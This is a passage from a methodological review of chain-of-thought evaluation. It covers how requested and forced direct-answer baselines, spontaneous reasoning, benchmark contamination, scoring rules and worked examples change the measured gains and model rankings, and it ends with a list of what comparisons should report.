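Comparing models can't fully isolate the effect of spontaneous reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. The researchers therefore ran each model on GSM8K and MATH-500 with four versions of the sentence that asks for only the final answer, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

The share of long answers changed by at least 20 percentage points between versions for 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. In every one of these models, requested accuracy rose as that share rose, while forced accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the written reasoning raises accuracy in the requested baseline, because the model and the questions were the same each time.

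Because of spontaneous reasoning, a gain over the requested baseline also applies only to the wording tested. On GSM8K, changing the wording reversed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs with the requested baseline, but only 1% with the forced baseline. On average, accuracy was higher under the requested baseline than under the forced baseline, by 7 points with one wording and 18 with another.

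The researchers also tested two prompts at opposite extremes. One gave no instruction about showing working, and practically every GSM8K answer was long. Changing the baseline then reversed the order of 49.8% of model pairs, about what random ordering would produce. This is because, under the formula, when w is 1 for every model, the expected gain over the requested baseline is zero for all of them, so only small differences determine the order.

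The other prompt was the one that banned working outright but still left a third of the answers long. With it, changing the baseline reversed 16.3% of pairs, so even a very firm instruction removed only part of the problem. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six prompts.

### Findings that depend on the baseline

To test whether stronger models gain more from chain of thought, Ariel and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's gain to its baseline accuracy. They measured accuracy and gain on different templates because the gain is calculated by subtracting the baseline accuracy. If they had used the same template for both, a model that did badly on it by chance would have seemed both weaker and more helped by reasoning.

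The table shows how many extra points of gain went with each extra 10 points of baseline accuracy.

| | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.3 | +10.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +3.3 | +8.2 |

On MATH-500, stronger models gained considerably more than weaker ones with the forced baseline, but almost the same with the requested baseline. On GSM8K the direction reversed, though neither slope was clearly different from zero on its own. The slopes clearly differed from each other on all three benchmarks, and the corrected gain accounted for 79% to 102% of the difference.

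The evidence is weaker when an outside measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, replaces baseline accuracy. Models that scored higher on this index, which combines many benchmarks, gained more from step-by-step prompting under both baselines. The gain again rose less with capability under the requested baseline, but the difference between the two baselines was clear only on BIG-Bench Hard.

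Gains were also compared within eight series of models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, gains rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, they rose in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced baseline. The slopes in the table were steeper under the forced baseline, which seems to contradict the MATH-500 counts. The slopes are more informative, because the counts don't measure how much the gains rose and some series may contain only two models.

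Spontaneous reasoning also affects measurements unrelated to step-by-step prompting. In five-shot prompting, the evaluator puts five example questions with their answers before the real question. When Ariel and colleagues added examples that gave answers without reasoning steps, average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.67 points in the requested baseline but rose by 2.87 points in the forced baseline.

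The examples taught the models something useful about the task or the format, which is why accuracy rose in the forced baseline. They also nearly stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the average w from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, accuracy fell because losing the reasoning hurt more than the examples helped. Both measurements are correct, but someone who saw only the requested baseline might conclude that examples confuse models.

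On BIG-Bench Hard, the same examples raised accuracy by 21.72 points in the requested baseline, mostly because they taught the models to put their answers in a box. When answers were scored by content, the gain was only 1.42 points.

The same problem affects tests of built-in thinking modes. The researchers turned on thinking in eight of the models, seven of them from the Qwen family, and measured how much it helped on GSM8K. Changing the baseline reversed the order of 11 of the 28 pairs of models. The exact share of reversals may not hold elsewhere, because the group was small and fairly uniform and some models ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

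### Choosing a baseline

The best baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that plans to ask a model for only the answer should measure the requested baseline with the exact prompt it will use. Any reasoning the model adds during the test will also appear in practice, so the measured gain is the improvement the company would get by asking for steps. For model A, that improvement is only 12 points.

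Measuring how much written reasoning helps a model requires a baseline without any, and the forced baseline comes much closer to that. It also gives nearly the same result however the request is worded. However, starting a model's reply and cutting it short can affect more than its reasoning. Lei and colleagues found that models sometimes calculated inside the box or left it unreadable. In a related problem, the forced reply to the fraction question from the start of the report was "10 × 3/2" when the correct answer was 3/2, so the model had found the right number but put it in the wrong form.

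Format can greatly affect the measured gain from chain of thought. On BIG-Bench Hard, a Mistral model with 8.9 billion parameters scored 17.8% in the forced baseline with strict scoring and 48.5% with content scoring. Its gain from chain of thought was 59.6 points with strict scoring and 33.8 points with content scoring.

Forcing can also make a model more accurate. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote long answers in the requested baseline, but even with content scoring it got only 36.2% of MATH-500 right there, compared with 50.7% in the forced baseline. The correction can't account for this difference because it assumes that short requested answers and forced answers are equally accurate. Leaving this model out barely changed the share of reversed pairs, so the main result doesn't depend on it. A larger Qwen model showed a similar difference of 11 points on GSM8K.

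To estimate the loss from using the wrong baseline, Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and chooses those with the largest measured gains. If the team chose by forced gains but then used its models with a request for the final answer, it lost 8.80 points per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.08 on MATH-500, compared with choosing by requested gains. The opposite mistake lost only 2 to 3 points. The difference makes sense because forced gains can favour models like A that would have reasoned anyway.

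Multiplying the forced gains by 1 − w avoided most of this loss. On MATH-500, the gap between the team's choice and the best possible choice fell from 13.2 points to 0.8, and on GSM8K it fell from 9.8 to 2.4. A sample of 50 mathematics questions was enough to estimate w accurately.

A team that doesn't yet know how it will use its models can run what the researchers call a split pilot. Every model answers the same 100 questions with chain of thought. For the baseline, it answers 50 of them on request and the other 50 in forced form, with the same division for every model. The team subtracts each baseline score from the chain-of-thought score for the same question and averages the results. The average is roughly halfway between the two gains:

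split gain ≈ C − (R + F) ÷ 2

For the invented models, this gives 36 points for A and 40 for B, so the team would choose B. If it then used the forced baseline, it would lose 20 points of gain, because A gains 60 there and B gains 40. Choosing A would risk a loss of 28 points under the requested baseline. With only two models, picking the larger split gain always minimizes the larger possible loss, if the estimates are accurate.

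The split pilot also worked with the real panel. The researchers scored each pilot by its loss under whichever baseline gave the higher loss. On GSM8K, the split pilot's loss was 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two pilots that used a single baseline, and it had the lowest loss of the three on all four benchmarks. It needs no extra replies from the models. A team that already knows how it will use the models would still do slightly better by using all its questions on the baseline that matches that use.

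### Where the correction failed

The correction, multiplying by 1 − w, didn't work on HotpotQA, the benchmark that the researchers had held back. Changing the baseline again reversed about 21% of pairs. With content scoring, 84 pairs were in the wrong order before the correction and 88 after it.

Length was a poor sign of reasoning on these questions. With the 16-token cutoff, 37% of requested answers were long, but the judge found reasoning in only a fifth of those. A 64-token cutoff, which allows for long names, missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning. Before the final check, the researchers predicted that long answers, by the 64-token cutoff, would account for at least half of the variation between models in how far the two baselines differed, but they accounted for about 2%.

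Chain of thought also did very little on HotpotQA, where the average gain was 0.9 points over the requested baseline and −1.3 over the forced one. When all the gains are close to zero, almost any small change can reorder the models, and changing the template alone reversed 13% of pairs. The reversals on HotpotQA therefore matter less than those in mathematics, where gains were often 30 points or more. But the failure limits the correction to tasks with short answers on which reasoning makes replies noticeably longer.

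### Models that always reason

Every model in the study either had no thinking mode or could run with it off. Some of the strongest commercial models can no longer run without thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, lists several Claude models on which thinking cannot be disabled, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe thinking in Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, as "always-on". OpenAI does not let developers set reasoning effort to "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists only low, medium and high settings for Gemini 4 Argon.

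An evaluator can ask a model with hidden reasoning for only the final answer, but the model may reason at length before giving a one-word reply. The baseline then contains reasoning even though w, counted from the visible text, is close to zero, so the correction would wrongly leave the gain almost unchanged. To avoid this, evaluators would have to count the hidden tokens too. OpenAI and Google report how many each reply used, and Anthropic includes them in the output it bills for.

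The forced baseline isn't always available either. Ariel and colleagues could use it on Qwen4-Max because Alibaba's service lets evaluators write the start of the model's reply. Anthropic has removed this option from Claude 4.6 and later models, whether thinking is on or off. For example, evaluators can run Opus 4.8 without thinking, but they can't start its answer.

A strict token limit doesn't solve the problem, because it covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit before writing any answer. Turning off hidden reasoning doesn't guarantee a direct answer either. According to Google's documentation page *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write "reasoning-style text" in its reply when the developer sets its thinking budget to zero.

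If a model always reasons before answering, evaluators can compare its performance at low and high reasoning effort. This comparison measures the benefit of additional reasoning, which may be much smaller than the benefit of reasoning compared with none.

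## What published comparisons of prompting methods still show

Readers can't treat every reported gain from chain of thought as a minimum. They could if spontaneous reasoning were the only problem with published comparisons, but memorisation and tests that are too easy can also affect the same studies, and these problems don't all bias the result in the same direction.

| Problem | Direct-answer score | Step-by-step score | Measured gain |
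|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reasoning | Too high | Unaffected | Too small |
| Memorised answers | Too high | Little affected, if the model could solve the problem anyway | Too small |
| Memorised solutions | Little affected | Too high | Too large |
| Scores near 100% | Little room to rise | Little room to rise | Differences between methods hidden |

Suppose a model would get 40% right without reasoning in steps and 80% with it, a true gain of 40 points. Spontaneous reasoning adds 15 points to its direct score and memorised answers add 5, while memorised solutions add 10 points to its step-by-step score. The measured gain is then 90 − 60 = 30 points, which is too small. If the evaluator prevents spontaneous reasoning by making the model answer immediately, the measured gain becomes 90 − 45 = 45 points, which is too large. Without knowing the size of each error, a reader can't tell whether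 a published gain is too high or too low.

### Gains in mathematics and symbolic tasks

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024 to find out which kinds of task benefit from chain of thought. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

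They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The table shows average accuracy in percent without worked examples in the prompt. The first four rows are averages of the published scores for each model, and together they make up the paper's mathematical category. (GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.)

| Benchmark or category | Direct | Step by step |
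|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.1 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 12.9 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 21.7 | 49.3 |
| GPQA | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| Symbolic tasks | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning about everyday language | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Something was probably wrong with the GPQA prompts or scoring. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% in both conditions, about what guessing among four options would give. GPT-4o did no better than Llama 2 7B, although on MMLU-Pro with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 72.1% and Llama 2 7B scored 19.9%. Leaving GPQA out raises the average mathematical gain from about 28 points to 37.

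The instruction for the direct condition on CommonsenseQA was "Only write the answer", followed by the required format. The paper doesn't print the wording for GSM8K or MATH, but the researchers released their prompts and the models' replies.

Because models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reason by default, the researchers revised their prompts until the direct replies were short. As a check, they recorded how many characters came before the answer in each reply. On GSM8K, each model's average was between 22 and 37 characters for direct replies, compared with 437 to 1,048 for step-by-step replies.

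An average can hide a few long replies, but not many. If a share s of a model's direct replies had contained a solution of the usual length, the average position would be at least s times the average position in the step-by-step condition:

s ≤ average position when answering directly ÷ average position with steps

For GPT-4o on GSM8K, this gives 28 ÷ 1,035, or about 3%. The highest figure among the 14 models is 7%, so full written solutions can't have raised the direct scores much. The check would miss a calculation as short as "23 − 20 + 6" and any working that the model wrote after its answer.

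The results that Sprague and colleagues took from other papers lack this protection. When a paper tried several direct prompts, they used the one with the highest score. They chose step-by-step prompts the same way, but a direct prompt can score highest because it lets the model reason. This may be one reason why the gain on math was only 12.3 points in those papers, though they also used other models and tasks.

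Sprague and colleagues give four reasons why contamination shouldn't undermine their conclusions. All of them concern memorised answers.

They first point out that they included small models, which have less capacity to memorise. But small size does little to prevent memorisation if a model has seen enough copies of a solution. Their smallest open models had 7 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained to recite solutions from MATH.

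They also argue that models can't have memorised much of a dataset, such as GSM8K-Hard, if they answer its questions badly without step-by-step reasoning. This is a good argument that the models haven't memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out that they have practised the method. A model trained on thousands of similar solutions will be familiar with the method even when the numbers are larger.

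They also reply that they included newer datasets, such as MuSR and BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks. These datasets are mostly not mathematical, which makes them better evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps little outside mathematics than that it helps in mathematics. Finally, they note that the papers they reviewed cover older models. But older models can be contaminated too. GPT-4, for example, was trained on GSM8K and MATH problems.

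Practice on written solutions is a more serious worry than memorised answers, because it could produce the paper's main finding. If developers trained models on written solutions mostly in mathematics, reasoning step by step might help the models mostly in mathematics. The results can't rule out some effect from practice, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. For example, reasoning step by step also greatly helped ChatGPT join the last letters of words, although it showed no sign of practice on that task.

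An experiment in the paper also suggests a simpler reason for the gain in mathematics. The researchers had models write a plan for each problem as a Python program, then finish solving it in different ways. The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-4o mini, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 |
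| Plan, then written steps | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| Chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| Plan, then run the program | 90.5 | 70.4 |

Having a plan helped only slightly. Most of the benefit came from writing out the calculations, and this benefit remained on GSM8K-Hard, where a solution memorised from GSM8K would contain the wrong numbers. So the models were calculating, whether or not they had practised the method.

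The MMLU results vary more between models than the paper's summary suggests. Sprague and colleagues report that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU. The share was close to that for Llama 3.1 70B, which gained only 1.9 points in total, but it was 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The researchers also counted questions where the equals sign appeared only in the model's reply, so the measure partly reflects which questions a model has learned to answer with equations.

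The finding that step-by-step reasoning adds little on common-sense questions is fairly secure. On CommonsenseQA, most models began their answer within about ten characters, which left little room for unprompted reasoning that could have shrunk the measured gain. Small gains on some other tests are weaker evidence that steps add little. GPT-4o answered 98.1% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a science quiz, correctly without steps, so no prompting method could have helped much.

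### Step-by-step prompts on science questions

Newer models seemed to benefit less in a study from the Wharton School. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This is not a mathematics benchmark, although some of the questions may need calculation. Each model answered every question 25 times in each of three conditions:

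- Direct: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- Step by step: "Think step by step."
- Default: no added instruction and no required answer format.

Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt improved average accuracy over the direct condition by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest improvement, 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Among the three models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini improved by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse.

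The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet conflict with those of Sprague and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning did not help a version of the same model on GPQA. This conflict is another reason to distrust their GPQA scores.

The small gains that reasoning models get from chain-of-thought prompts don't show that reasoning matters less, although the paper's title suggests that chain of thought is losing its value. Telling these models to answer "without any explanation or thinking" may only shorten the visible reply, so the comparison measures how much it helps to ask for steps from a model that already takes them. This is still useful for users to know, because asking for steps made replies 20% to 80% slower.

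The default condition supports the same interpretation, since most models wrote brief reasoning before answering even without instructions. Meincke and colleagues therefore advise users to consider that many models already reason, and warn that demanding a direct answer can reduce accuracy. Their default prompt also dropped the required answer format, so formatting could explain part of any difference from the other conditions.

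In the direct condition, models without built-in reasoning were asked to answer directly, and the online report doesn't include a count of the replies that contained reasoning anyway. The share was probably modest, because Lei and colleagues found that most models left out written reasoning on multiple-choice questions when told to. But it could still affect comparisons between models. GPT-4o mini may have gained less than Gemini 2.0 Flash because reasoning steps helped it less, or because its direct replies already contained more reasoning.

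The researchers also counted how many questions each model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, step-by-step prompting improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result by 10.1% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2%. They concluded that reasoning can cause a model to make mistakes on questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

This is plausible, but the measure greatly magnifies small changes. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly falls from 100% to 98%, its average accuracy barely changes, but its chance of 25 correct answers in a row falls to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A model that had memorised some of the answers would also be unusually consistent when answering directly. So the falls show that written reasoning varies more between attempts, but its average accuracy could still be higher.

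### Worked examples for strong models

Another common comparison uses step-by-step reasoning in both conditions and tests whether worked examples improve it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to "reason step by step" and put its final answer in a box. Some also contained worked examples, usually eight.

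The study had no direct-answer condition, so spontaneous reasoning could not distort the result. Without that condition, the study can show whether examples add anything to a request for chain of thought, but not whether chain of thought itself helps.

The paper first had to correct a scoring fault. Two widely used evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer. Models given no worked examples tended to put the answer in a box and then sometimes mention another number. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6, but the program recorded 12. The worked examples ended with "So the answer is" and the number, which led models to end their replies in a form from which the program could extract the answer correctly.

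With the original scoring, including examples in the prompt seemed to improve reasoning. When the researchers scored the boxed answer instead, prompts without examples did best. That first comparison was unfair to prompts with examples because it corrected only the scores of prompts without them. After the researchers corrected all the scores, accuracy with examples was about the same as without them or lower, across most strong models and several ways of choosing examples.

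Data from Sprague and colleagues independently support this explanation. With eight examples, Llama 3.1 70B's step-by-step accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.6% to 96.1%. The share of replies with no readable answer fell from 10.5% to 0.1%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

Formatting explains why examples used to seem helpful, but not why they fail to improve reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong models ignore the examples. Accuracy mostly held up when the team replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX" or shuffled all the words. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, were low for the examples.

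Yet the examples did change the models' answers, even though they did not improve overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B got almost the same number of GSM8K questions wrong with and without examples, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Another 92 were wrong only without examples, and 91 only with them. A model that ignored the examples would have gotten the same questions wrong both times.

The researchers also suggest that strong models have already learned so much step-by-step reasoning in training that a few more examples don't help. This is close to the task contamination explanation, and it fits their finding that examples did help Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B. But those models are also less capable, and the study didn't vary training data. Giving every model the same practice first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show whether the older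 models still needed examples.

If practice is the reason, examples should still help strong models on tasks they haven't practised, and one result from Sprague and colleagues suggests that they do. On the part of MuSR about assigning people to teams, a single worked example raised step-by-step accuracy from 65.2% to 89.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 48.8% to 90.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sprague and colleagues think the example clarified a complicated final step. Qwen 2 72B did not improve, but the gains for Llama and Gemini are a good reason not to extend the findings on GSM8K and MATH to unfamiliar tasks. Strong models also have little room for improvement on GSM8K.

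### Whether contamination hid a method's benefit

Researchers sometimes use contamination to explain their own disappointing results. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph of numbers and operations, first by fine-tuning them on example graphs and then with reinforcement learning. For arithmetic problems, a program runs the graph to get the answer.

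To look for contamination, they used a method called CoDeC. It measures how predictable a test item's text is to the model, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset:

Δ = average log-probability of the text after another item − average log-probability of the text alone

Adding another item as context usually makes an unfamiliar item easier to predict, because it shows the style. If it makes the item harder to predict (Δ below zero), the method counts the item being predicted as memorised. The table shows the percentage of items counted as memorised. Pythia-1.4B is a reference model whose training data predate both benchmarks.

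| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 70.8 | 78.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9 | 1.3 |

The researchers infer that models can solve much of MATH by recall, and that this "attenuates the measured effect of any reasoning method". The scores are good evidence that the four models had been exposed to these benchmarks or very similar material, but they don't show how many questions the models could answer from memory. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a solution can become more predictable to a model that still can't write it out. Heavy training on similar problems might also make Δ negative, because a model already trained on the style gains little from another example.

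Senatorov and colleagues made a control version of GSM8K, called GSM8K+, in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ have new meanings that change from problem to problem. It scored 0% for every model, and they argue that only memorisation of the original text can explain the difference. But GSM8K+ also adds definitions of the operators, in a format the models had never seen. Another item from the same dataset would show the models that format, which could make Δ positive whether or not they had memorised the original problems.

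If contamination were hiding the method's benefit, the benefit should be larger on clean data. The next table shows average accuracy, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning on graphs.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on graphs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ | 33 | 35 |
| MATH | 14 | 19 |
| iGSM, computer-generated word problems | 47 | 59 |
| Entailment, science proofs | 9 | 13 |
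| ProofWriter, logical proofs | 48 | 61 |

The improvement was smallest on GSM8K+, the dataset with no sign of contamination, and larger on MATH. These results don't support the claim, but they don't disprove it either, because the datasets differ in difficulty. The researchers also say contamination may explain modest gains on the original GSM8K, but their main results don't include that benchmark.

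On MATH, ordinary reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning reached 61%, against 19% for graphs. The researchers suggest that free-form methods can exploit memorised solutions in a way that graphs can't. That is possible, but the gap was widest for Qwen3-4B (85% against 30%), not for Falcon 3 3B, which had by far the highest contamination score. With only four models, this is weak evidence. Still, a simpler explanation is that competition problems are hard to express as a graph of basic operations, especially for a small model that has to set up the whole calculation without words.

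Their other evidence of memorisation has an even simpler explanation. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B wrote a graph for each GSM8K+ problem and then stated an answer, which matched the original GSM8K answer 42% of the time. The researchers attribute these matches to memory, but a model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic would also give the original answer. Qwen3-4B's graphs were correct for 44% of the problems, so it may have worked through them using the usual meanings of the symbols. Changing the numbers as well as the operators would separate the two explanations, because a memorised answer would stay the same while ordinary arithmetic would give a new one.

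### What a comparison needs to report

These studies are hard to interpret mainly because they leave out measurements, most of which are easy to make. The table lists what a paper needs to report and the question readers can answer with each item.

| Report | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts, thinking settings, token limits and any text the evaluator puts at the start of a reply | Which baseline did the study use? |
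| For each model and benchmark, the share of direct replies that are long, and how many of a sample contain reasoning | How much reasoning entered the direct condition? |
| Hidden reasoning tokens, where the developer reveals them | Did the model reason before a short reply? |
| Accuracy in both conditions, as well as the gain | Are the scores close to 100% or to guessing? |
| The scoring rule and the share of unreadable answers in each condition | Did one method only improve the formatting? |
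| Both conditions on the original problems and on versions with new numbers | Did the model memorise answers or solutions? |
| What is known about training on the task | Is the result likely to hold for unfamiliar tasks? |
| Several prompt wordings, with margins of error | Could wording or chance explain the difference? |

Testing altered problems is useful only if the paper reports both conditions. The effect of memorisation on the gain is then:

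gain on originals − gain on altered problems = (fall in step-by-step accuracy) − (fall in direct accuracy)

Each fall is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the altered problems. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-Math's direct accuracy on MATH training problems fell by 18 points, while its accuracy with written reasoning hardly changed. A study using only the originals would have understated the gain from written reasoning by roughly that much. If the step-by-step score had fallen more than the direct score, the study would have overstated the gain. The calculation can't detect practice, which should help with both versions of the problems.

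A paper that ranks models by how much they benefit from reasoning should give results for both the requested and the forced baseline, because Ariel and colleagues found that switching between them reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. If a developer doesn't allow forced answers, the paper can still state that the gain it reports applies only to the instruction it used.

If a study publishes the models' full replies, readers can do many of the other checks later. Sprague and colleagues published theirs, so anyone can still count how many of the direct answers contained a calculation, a number that can't be worked out from the average position of the answer.
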